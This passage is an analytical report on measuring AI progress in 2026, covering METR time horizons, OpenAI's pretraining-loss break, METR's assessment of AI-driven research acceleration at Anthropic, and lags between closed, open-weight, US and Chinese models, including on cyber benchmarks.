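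In an analysis by Alexander Barry, METR (2026) examined how much its statistical choices affected its time horizon estimates. Fitting other reasonable curves lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. Leaving out the publicly available tasks reduced Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to about 7, almost entirely because this removed its high scores on a few research-engineering problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks.

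In one check, Barry changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this was strictly better than its actual performance, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Occasional failures on very easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, so it reaches 50% at a longer task length. The shallower curve also helps explain why the 80% horizon of recent models has grown more slowly than the 50% horizon. Commenters on *METR Time Horizons* noticed that Opus 4.6 looked far less exceptional at 80%.

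In May 2026, METR added Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. At the post-2023 pace, a horizon of 12 hours in early February would have passed 16 hours by the end of March.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found in METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), that public models' abilities relevant to AI research were rising quickly and becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models were weaker at judgement than at coding. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and the METR staff who scored them considered none useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical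 arguments.

Longer tasks restore some room to measure more capable models, but calibrating the tasks takes a lot of human work. A 40-hour task takes one person a week, and several people have to complete it before their average time means much. Open-ended tasks also need an expert to judge every answer. Both kinds of work increase as models improve, while the time between model releases has been shrinking.

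### A record of pretraining loss

Pretraining loss doesn't depend on a supply of difficult tasks. During pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token, a word or fragment of a word, in a huge body of text. The loss on a test text of N tokens is

L = −(1 ÷ N) × the sum of ln(p),

where p is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of ln(2), or about 0.69. Perplexity is e^L, which in this case is 2, as if the model were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time. Lower is better.

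On November 22, 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models going back to GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of its own code that the models had not seen in training. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), he points out that pretraining loss is independent of the later reinforcement learning stage, in which models learn to solve science problems, write code and act as assistants. The loss can therefore help separate improvements in pretraining from the gains that came with reasoning models.

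Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the pretraining loss of 13 OpenAI models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until a break in February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after it, which is 7.1 times as fast. Their chart also shows an unreleased internal model, which they left out of the fit. With so few models, the newer slope is much less certain than a figure as precise as 7.1 implies.

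### Why scaling laws predicted a slowdown

Scaling laws are formulas, found by experiment, that relate loss to the resources used in training. A common form is

L = E + A × C^(−α)

where C is effective compute, E is the loss that remains however good the model is, because text is partly unpredictable, and A and α are constants. Each tenfold increase in effective compute removes the same fraction of the reducible loss, the part above E. Suppose that fraction is a fifth. Starting from 0.50, the reducible loss goes to 0.40, then 0.32, then 0.256. The falls are 0.10, 0.08 and 0.064. If developers increase effective compute by the same factor each year, loss should therefore fall more slowly each year. OpenAI's record has the opposite shape.

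In this formula, the speed at which loss falls is proportional to the logarithm of effective compute's yearly growth factor, so making loss fall seven times as fast means raising that factor to the seventh power. If OpenAI's effective compute for pretraining had been growing fivefold a year, it would now have to grow about 78,000-fold a year (5^7), which is hard to believe. If it had been growing only 1.5-fold a year, the new rate would be about 17-fold. So the break is probably this large in large part because OpenAI's pretraining had improved so little beforehand.

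That fits an explanation in *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026). gw writes that it was widely known that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On gw's account, once OpenAI had solved its pretraining problems, it could apply the ideas it had accumulated and do several larger training runs on chips it had already acquired. gw considers this the hypothesis to beat, though not certainly right, and criticises Cotra and colleagues for leaving it out.

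I find gw's account the most plausible starting point because it fits the date of the break and explains both the slow earlier years and the fast recent months. If OpenAI is catching up, loss should fall more slowly once the backlog of ideas and chips runs out. If AI-driven research is behind the change, the rate should hold steady or increase. Both explanations can be partly true, since AI could have helped OpenAI fix its pretraining.

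A third possible explanation is that newer models trained on more code, or on code more like OpenAI's. Either would lower their loss on this fixed sample by more than it improved their predictions of other text. Results on several kinds of text would help to settle this.

The other public series don't show a matching break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a hypothesis that METR researchers published on December 5 to explain why OpenAI's loss departs from its trend while the ECI and METR's own index, the MCI, stay on theirs. The researchers suggest that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. Loss measures one prediction at a time, but a benchmark score also depends on how much a model gains from writing out more reasoning. A model could have a much better base and still gain less from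 thinking at length, which would leave its benchmark scores on trend. METR describes the note as less thoroughly reviewed than its usual research.

### What the series say about takeoff

One of Davidson's warning signs was software progress at more than twice its 2020–2023 pace. This sign concerns software alone, so Epoch AI's finding that reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as others does not establish that it has appeared. Time horizons and the ECI also rise when developers spend more on chips for training or let models use more computing power per answer, and developers did both in the same period.

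The public series are better evidence about when takeoff might start than about how fast it will go. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, makes this distinction about METR's November assessment of Anthropic, which he considers strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research and moderate evidence for an intelligence explosion. A rising ECI shows that capability is increasing, but not whether AI's own contribution, as distinct from that of people and chips, is large enough to sustain an explosion.

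Todd estimated in spring 2026 that this contribution was still small. He thought AI had made Anthropic's researchers about 1.6 times as productive, well below their own estimates. Because research also needs computing power, that would make overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast, too little to explain the threefold jump that Mythos Preview seemed to represent on Anthropic's internal index. Todd thought a fluke or an unusually large training run was a more likely explanation.

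Most of the tasks behind these numbers also have answers that a computer can check. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looked at areas beyond software, such as self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs, and found similar exponential growth but very different horizons. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude. Automatic checks can also overstate the quality of the work. According to METR's *Notes*, software maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written changes that pass the tests in a popular coding benchmark.

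Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the benchmark trend with data that OpenAI and Google released about AI use inside their companies. He estimated the METR horizons of their models from ECI scores. At 80% success, those estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact ratios deserve little weight because they involve horizons longer than METR could reliably measure. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's trend. This matters more than the ratios, because a widening gap would make progress on checkable tasks a poor guide to the pace of research automation, while a constant gap would only delay that automation.

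How much these series should change a forecast of takeoff speed depends on whether skill at checkable tasks carries over to choosing research directions. If it does, the faster growth since 2024 is a sign that the feedback loop is close, but if it doesn't, that growth could continue for years while people still decide what to investigate. METR's new task of designing AI evaluations tests this more directly than another doubling of the time horizon would. No model has yet produced a design that METR's staff would use, so even a few successes would be evidence that the skill carries over.

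## Acceleration inside one company: the 2026 assessment of Anthropic

Benchmarks can show that AI is getting better at the kind of work AI researchers do, but not how much it speeds up a company's research. Measuring that requires the company's own records. In 2026 METR reviewed two of Anthropic's risk reports and spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data.

### A threshold at twice the old pace

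Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contains a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gives its two conditions, as they stood in the version that took effect in July 2026:

- Anthropic observes or expects overall capabilities to progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research.
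- The acceleration is plausibly due to AI automating that research, rather than to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

A developer working at twice its old pace makes a year's progress in six months. Because the baseline is the fastest sustained rate, Anthropic can't meet the threshold just by recovering from a slow year. But it can meet the threshold by expecting an acceleration it hasn't yet measured. The second condition is easier to dispute, because people who agree that AI plausibly caused a speed-up can still disagree about how much of the doubling has to come from AI.

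The July wording was recent. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published that August, lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the changes since the previous report.

### The February report and its staff survey

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk that Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field. Much of its evidence was not public. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic relied on in-house tests of research ability, monitoring for signs of acceleration, and a survey of staff who used the model.

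METR found that this evidence did not adequately support Anthropic's conclusion. The survey had too few respondents, and its answer options were too coarse. METR also objected to how Anthropic had framed the questions, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. More fundamentally, the argument did not account for how much AI could accelerate research before automating all of it. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because its own tests had since shown that Opus 4.6 could not do research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating any of those fields.

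METR had reason to distrust surveys of this kind, because its own 2025 trial had shown that self-reports can be wrong even about the direction of an effect. The trial took tasks that experienced open-source developers had to do anyway and randomly assigned which ones they could use AI for. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower on average.

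Newer models do speed developers up, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), but METR no longer considers this kind of trial reliable. Some developers declined to take part, and others withheld tasks they expected AI to speed up, so the trial missed some of the work that AI accelerates most. Many developers now also run several AI agents at once. If a task takes four hours instead of three, the trial records a slowdown, even if the developer finished three other tasks in the meantime. METR has been exploring alternatives, such as using software to analyse coding agents' transcripts.

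Anthropic staff's estimates of their productivity gains kept rising. A forum thread started by wunan discusses figures for Claude Opus 4.5, whose heaviest users at the company reported a median gain of 2x and a mean of more than 3x. Several readers doubted the figures, and one cited METR's trial. By April 2026, the average in a staff survey was 4x.

According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a literal fourfold gain would mean that Anthropic would be equally willing to keep its AI or to trade it for technical staff who worked four times as fast at everything, including meetings, reading and thinking. Redwood Research thought so large a gain very unlikely.

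### Eight times as much code

Output is harder to misjudge than productivity, and Anthropic reported that its contributors each merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, tried to work out what this implied about research.

Suppose researchers used to spend half their time on code, and AI doesn't help with the other half. In a standard economic model that gives the two kinds of work equal weight, research output rises by

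8^0.5 × 1^0.5 ≈ 2.8.

Eight times the code would therefore be worth about as much as having every researcher work 2.8 times as fast. The estimate hardly changes if code is a better or worse substitute for other work, because researchers shift their time towards whatever is most useful. The exception is the extreme case where every experiment needs a fixed amount of both code and other work. Free code would then let researchers spend all their time on the other work instead of half of it. They could run twice as many experiments, which would need twice as much code rather than eight times as much.

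The weak point of this estimate is its assumption that a line of code is worth as much as before. In METR's 2025 trial, ten developers who worked both with and without AI wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines on the tasks where AI was available. Dividing the eightfold increase in code by a middle value of 1.83 leaves 4.4 times as much code, which implies a gain of about 2.1. Kwa's colleague Nate Rush thought AI might be 1.5 times as verbose and that about half of the code might have very little value. Those adjustments would leave 2.7 times as much code, which implies a gain of 1.6.

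Some of the extra code is also work nobody would have bothered to do by hand, and code for Anthropic's products may not help its research much. Kwa's central estimate was a gain of about 2.5 from coding agents alone. AI's help with other tasks would raise it.

Faster researchers still have to wait for experiments. Kwa used a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, in which the pace of research is proportional to

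labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45.

If computing power stays the same, a 2.8-fold gain in labour makes research 1.8 times as fast, and a 3.5-fold gain makes it twice as fast. An eightfold increase in code therefore does not necessarily mean that research has doubled in speed. In April, Anthropic had described its acceleration as "well short of" a doubling and said that it came mostly from engineering rather than research judgement. Kwa considered that statement consistent with his own estimate.

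### August: just below the threshold

Anthropic published its second risk report of 2026 on August 14. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code merged into Anthropic's production systems. The company still rated the risk from automated research as low, but the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says it was noticeably less confident in that rating because its best task-based tests had become too easy to measure further progress.

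In the public version of its report, Anthropic stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version, which was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's central estimate there was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied acceleration by a factor of 1.97 and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

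The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in the estimate. If errors were equally likely in either direction, the chance that the threshold had been met would be almost 50%. Anthropic's belief that its estimate was too high lowers that chance but does not make it negligible. Readers of the public version could not tell whether the threshold had clearly been missed or had an almost even chance of having been met.

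METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on November 5, 2026, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low. But METR found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

On the same day, METR released a much broader study of the company, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work lasted from August 12 to October 29 and took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. METR held about fifteen interviews with employees and examined benchmark results, headcount, AI use and the computing power used for training. It also saw Anthropic's own analyses of the speed-up and forecasts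 for a future model.

METR is a nonprofit funded by donations (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when it invited METR to do the study. METR took no payment, but it used Anthropic's models for free, mostly for data analysis.

The records included the date each model became available to most employees. This matters because a model can help build its successor for months before its own public release, or without ever being released. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself, so it relied on Anthropic's scores for them.

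Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They said a factor closer to 1.3 or 3 would not surprise them.

### What the index showed

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared the score's growth since October 2025 with its earlier growth.

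| Analysis | Growth since October 2025, as a multiple of earlier growth |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Anthropic's earlier estimate, without the newest internal models | about 1.7 |
| Other ways of analysing the data | 1.1–2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

A factor of 1.9 means that Anthropic made almost two years' worth of progress, at its earlier pace, in one year. The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty from the choice of models or the assumed distribution of task difficulty. According to Brinsa, most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well, so the range from 1.1 to 2.9 better shows how little the index alone can establish.

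METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. The index may have understated the ability of Anthropic's earlier models, in which case the company started from a higher level and has accelerated less than it seems. Or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would be a reason to give the 1.4 less weight.

The unreleased models helped distinguish a lasting acceleration from a single jump. In Anthropic's figures from spring 2026, the earlier trend was about 13.6 points a year, and Claude Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that trend. If the index had jumped by 5.8 points once and otherwise stayed on trend, it would have gained 12.6 points instead of 6.8 over the six months around the jump, an apparent acceleration of 1.9 times. Over a full year, that would have fallen to 1.4 times, and it would have kept shrinking over longer periods.

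Instead, the estimate rose once the data included newer internal models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the public models alone could still fit a one-time jump at Mythos, but that the internal models rule this out. METR said only that the internal models made a lasting change more plausible.

METR also gave reasons why its overall estimate could be wrong. The true acceleration would be higher if Anthropic was closer to automating its research than METR realised. It would be lower if factors other than AI mattered more, or if Anthropic's progress before late 2025 had been unusually slow. A slow baseline would also affect whether Anthropic met the threshold, because the policy compares progress with the fastest sustained rate. If that rate was 20% above the one METR used, the 1.9 figure would fall to about 1.6. Anthropic's benchmarks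 are also becoming too easy for its best models, which makes recent growth harder to measure.

### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Training compute had been growing for years, but steady growth adds about the same amount of progress each year. Compute could have caused the acceleration only by growing faster than before, and METR could check for that in Anthropic's records.

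With training compute ruled out, the remaining possible causes of the acceleration are AI's help with research, additional staff, more computing power for experiments, and discoveries that happen to make progress easier. METR judged that factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025. By October 2026, it thought AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, but called this judgement substantially uncertain. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help.

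The interviews showed no consensus among Anthropic's staff on AI's share. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the largest factor. The 80% is therefore METR's own interpretation of the evidence.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that compute for experiments matters as well as compute for training. When AI makes researchers faster, a company has a strong incentive to give them more chips for experiments. Using Greenblatt's formula, Tadepalli calculates that such an increase would reduce AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. In a rough version of the calculation, if experiment compute grows in step with AI's boost to labour, labour accounts for only 55% of their combined effect, which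 reduces METR's 80% to 44%.

This argument is based on Anthropic's incentives, not on a record of what it did. How to divide the credit between AI and the extra chips also depends on the question. If AI made the extra experiments worth running, then without AI Anthropic would also have lost the benefit of many of the extra chips. But to judge whether progress would accelerate with a fixed supply of chips, as in a software intelligence explosion, we have to leave out the extra chips' contribution, so Tadepalli's correction matters a great deal for that question.

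### Twelve times the productivity, twice the progress

In October 2026, Anthropic's staff said in informal Slack polls that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their work. They voted with emoji reactions, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence. Readers could easily mistake this figure, and several others like it, for the pace of AI progress.

| What the figure describes | Period | Factor |
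|---|---|---|
| Productivity, as staff estimated it | April 2026 | 4 |
| Code merged per contributor per day | April–June 2026 | 8 |
| Researcher speed from coding agents, as Kwa estimated it | April–June 2026 | about 2.5 |
| Productivity, as staff estimated it | October 2026 | about 12 |
| Growth of AECI compared with earlier growth | October 2025–October 2026 | 1.9 |

Only the last row measures how quickly the models improved. An experiment that takes an afternoon to set up instead of two days may still have to wait for chips. Ten quick experiments may yield nothing worth keeping, and easy ideas run out sooner when people work faster.

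Cotra nevertheless thinks a labour gain of about 10 times is plausible. She works backwards from the doubling of overall progress. Part of that progress comes from training compute, whose growth did not speed up, so software has to make up the difference. If software used to supply half of all progress, it must now advance three times as fast:

0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.

If it used to supply two-thirds, 2.5 times is enough. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of that factor, or 4 to 9 times. Faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so she raises her guess for the current gain to about 10 times. This is equivalent to each researcher working ten times as fast, not to having ten times as many researchers, who would get in one another's way.

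Her result is close to the staff's figure of 12, but this agreement only weakly supports either estimate. Using Greenblatt's weights instead of equal ones lowers the range from 4 to 9 to 3.5 to 7.4. If Anthropic also increased its experiment compute in step with labour, as Tadepalli suggests, a gain of 2 to 3 would be enough, before allowing for ideas becoming harder to find. A tenfold gain is also hard to reconcile with Todd's spring estimate that AI had made Anthropic's researchers about 1.6 times as productive. Either AI's usefulness rose extraordinarily quickly over the summer, or at least one of the estimates is badly wrong.

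### What Anthropic redacted

METR controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published text. METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether the missing material mattered. METR reported that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, including important intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

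Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its responsible scaling officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

The explanation is credible, since a detailed account of what speeds up research would be valuable to a competitor. But it means that developers have the strongest commercial reason to hide the evidence most useful for forecasting takeoff. Readers can check the argument from AECI, but on its own it is compatible with anything from a negligible acceleration to almost a tripling. They have to trust METR that the rest of the evidence supports a figure of about 2, and METR said this made readers rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

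How far to trust that judgement depends partly on METR's independence. According to Bot Mutiny, METR disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed the person's work. METR also noted that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. Midway through the study, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR had not yet reached a conclusion, so the public learned nothing about that division.

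### The threshold, met on expectations

In the first week of November, Anthropic told prospective investors in its securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, read METR's assessment and the policy and wrote that the company appeared to have already met it.

Anthropic amended the filing on November 10, declaring that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The policy allows either basis, so Anthropic could declare the threshold met without accepting that AI had already doubled the company's pace.

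Because the announcement is based on expectations about future models, forecasters get it earlier but will find it harder to check. Anthropic knows far more than outsiders about the models it is about to train, so its expectations are informative. It also risks legal liability if it misleads investors in such a filing. But investors may welcome news of rapid progress, and no measurement from October could disprove an expectation about future models.

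### What a doubling implies for takeoff

METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, but researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life", early indications that such contributions might come soon. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the details of the bottlenecks METR had considered, so outsiders can't judge how thoroughly METR looked or what it might have missed.

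Cotra argues that the acceleration could compound very quickly, because better AI will speed researchers up even more. She writes that a naive extrapolation would have superintelligence arriving within a year. But a single doubling isn't enough to tell whether the next one will take more or less time. Progress could also settle at the new pace, though even that would require AI's contribution to keep growing, because each further improvement takes more work to find.

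Davidson divides the feedback loop into three links and considers what the assessment implies about each. He now thinks the first link, from more capable AI to more research labour, is much stronger, because a moderate rise in the index came with a large rise in useful labour.

The second link is between labour and total research effort. A shortage of chips for experiments could cancel much of the gain here. Davidson thinks a doubling without faster growth in computing power rules out the most severe versions of this bottleneck, though a milder one could still appear later. His inference would be weaker if Anthropic had expanded its experiment compute in the way Tadepalli suggests.

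The third link runs from research effort back to more capable AI. Davidson thinks it is slightly stronger than he had believed, because some recent gains, such as those from reinforcement learning, were easier to obtain than expected. He adds that even without a self-sustaining explosion, automating AI research would make progress two to three times as fast, a pace he doesn't think society could handle.

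How much the assessment should change a forecast also depends on what the forecaster expected. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, so a reading near 2 should change Greenblatt's views considerably. Mowshowitz had already expected rapid acceleration and changed his own views only slightly.

In *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), METR considered what might follow if AI progress became three times as fast, including unprecedented growth in the world's energy use and a higher risk of disasters on the scale of COVID-19. METR reasoned that even maintaining the existing pace required investment that might be unsustainable, so a tripling could mean that AI was transforming research productivity. Anthropic's estimated speed-up is only a doubling and concerns one company, but it too came without faster growth in training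 compute.

The assessment can still have only a modest effect on a forecast of catastrophe. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the median expert's forecast for 2100 was 10% with rapid progress and 2% with slow progress. Someone who accepted those figures and raised their probability of rapid progress from 30% to 50% because of the assessment would raise their overall forecast from 4.4% to 6%.

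## How far the leader is ahead: measuring the gap between developers

Doubling Anthropic's pace lengthens its lead only if its rivals have sped up less. Checking this requires measuring the lead. Nobody can observe in advance how long a rival will take to catch up, so analysts usually take the follower's latest score, find the date the leader first reached it, and count the days since then.

### A worked example

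Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, published the weights of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model on November 4, 2026. The model scores 337 on the Progress Index, a scale from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis for comparing models over time. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) identifies the first closed model (one whose weights the developer keeps private) to reach that score as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, released 64 days earlier, on September 1. By December 3 the gap had grown to 93 days, and Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 368.

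The gap grew by 29 days because Moonshot released nothing better in the meantime. According to Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot was already selling access to the model on October 23, only 52 days after Fable 5.1 came out. The lag between the same two models is therefore 52, 64 or 93 days, depending on the end date.

The best American open-weight model on December 3 was Amazon's Ergo, with a score of 323. Claude Fable 5 had reached that level 177 days earlier. Ergo scored only 14 points below Kimi but was 84 days further behind, because the look-back date is always a model's release date. A difference of a few points can therefore change the measured lag by weeks.

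### Points and months

In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models had lagged the closed frontier since January by an average of four months, or 8 points on the ECI, its combined scale of model ability. But Epoch AI also found that the frontier had risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024. At that pace, 8 points take almost seven months:

8 ÷ 14 × 12 ≈ 6.9.

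The gap in points and the look-back method can disagree when the leader's score jumps. If the leader gains 8 points overnight, its lead in points grows by 8 immediately, but the date on which it passed the follower's score doesn't change. The look-back method then understates how much the follower must improve to match the leader. To estimate how long it could pause for safety work, a developer needs to know how soon others will catch up, and the gap in points is often the better starting point for that.

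### First company against second

The look-back method works worst for close competitors. On Epoch AI's scale, Google took the top public score on February 19, 2026, when it released Gemini 3.1 Pro (156.6). OpenAI took it back two weeks later with GPT-5.4 Pro (157.7) and extended its lead in April with GPT-5.5 Pro (159.4). Google had released nothing better by the end of May, so the look-back method would have put it 85 days behind OpenAI, even though Google had reached its score before OpenAI did. Most of that gap was time since Google's last big release.

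The scores are also too imprecise to establish which model is ahead. Epoch AI's interval for GPT-5.5 Pro (155.8 to 167.5) overlaps with its interval for Gemini 3.1 Pro (154.4 to 164.9).

Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), an essay on the state of AI in the second quarter, called the contest between OpenAI and Anthropic "too close to call". Nearly all insiders thought Anthropic was ahead in late 2025 and early 2026, but by spring many were returning to OpenAI's tools for coding and research.

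By October 23, Anthropic had a clearer public lead. Willison gives these scores on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, a separate scale from the Progress Index:

| Model | Company | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 58 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | 55 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 53 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 53 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 53 |

Anthropic was 5 points ahead of OpenAI and Google, but Moonshot was in second place. A single release can change these positions.

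### The United States against China

Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, an annual survey of the field, concluded that the performance gap between US and Chinese models had effectively closed, according to State of AI Report's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?*. Moonshot's second place seems to support that conclusion. But the think tank Brookings puts China's top models several months or more behind, and Second Thoughts estimated about eight months in spring 2026.

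Much of the disagreement arises because one measure compares scores and the other compares dates. State of AI Report illustrates the closing gap with DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025 that scored 79.8% on a mathematics test on which OpenAI's o1 had scored 79.2%. R1 was also ahead by less than one percentage point on two other benchmarks. But Raschka's method puts R1 at 130 days behind the closed frontier when it was released. A follower can match a leading model's scores and still be months behind, because the leader reached those scores earlier and has been working on something better since.

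The measured gap also depends on the choice of test. State of AI Report emphasizes LMArena, a leaderboard where users vote for the better of two models' answers. Chinese models had reached its top five. On everyday questions, users may not be able to tell a very good model from a slightly better one, so models can score nearly the same on such a leaderboard while harder tests still show a gap. In April 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on the ECI, a level Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed five months earlier.

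Second Thoughts prefers an estimate of eight months to the usual three to six, arguing that Chinese models do better on benchmarks than in real use and that their developers learn a great deal from American models. This estimate is an informed guess. It predates Kimi K3.1 Pro and so looks too high for general ability at the end of 2026. But new US restrictions may widen the gap again. *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026) describes the US lead as stretching to nine months, and *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) gives the same figure as an upper limit.

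### Closed models against open-weight ones

The gap between closed and open-weight models matters for misuse because it is roughly how long defenders have before anyone can download a model with a dangerous capability. In cybersecurity, the gap is longer than Raschka's three months. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry reports Epoch AI's October 2026 finding that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

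Results for GLM-5.3 vary widely with the test. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that it scored 84.5% on a benchmark that involves finding known vulnerabilities, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On a benchmark about developing working attacks, it came third behind those two among the models Z.ai tested. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, by Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), treats the model as the arrival of abilities that Claude Mythos Preview had introduced five months earlier. Depending on the measure, GLM-5.3 was therefore ahead of two leading closed models, five months behind, or up to seven months behind.

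The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar spread for the previous version, GLM-5.2. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared models on 70 short tasks and on simulated computer networks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got about as far over ten runs as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older.

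Open-weight models may therefore be closer to the frontier in individual skills than in long, independent work. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it is based on fewer tests. AISI also can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't sustain a long plan. The second explanation would matter more for AI research, which also depends on long projects.

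| Test | Period | Open-weight model | Months behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress Index (Raschka) | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 |
| ECI (Epoch AI) | January–May 2026 | Average of the best | 4 |
| Short cyber tasks (AISI) | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| Simulated network attack (AISI) | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 |
| Combined cyber index (Barry) | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 |

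In July, AISI found that open-weight models trailed closed models by four to seven months on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the gap had broadly held later in the year, when Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a closed model from June on three new simulated networks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a similar lag outside hacking, of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

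### A forecast of zero for December 3

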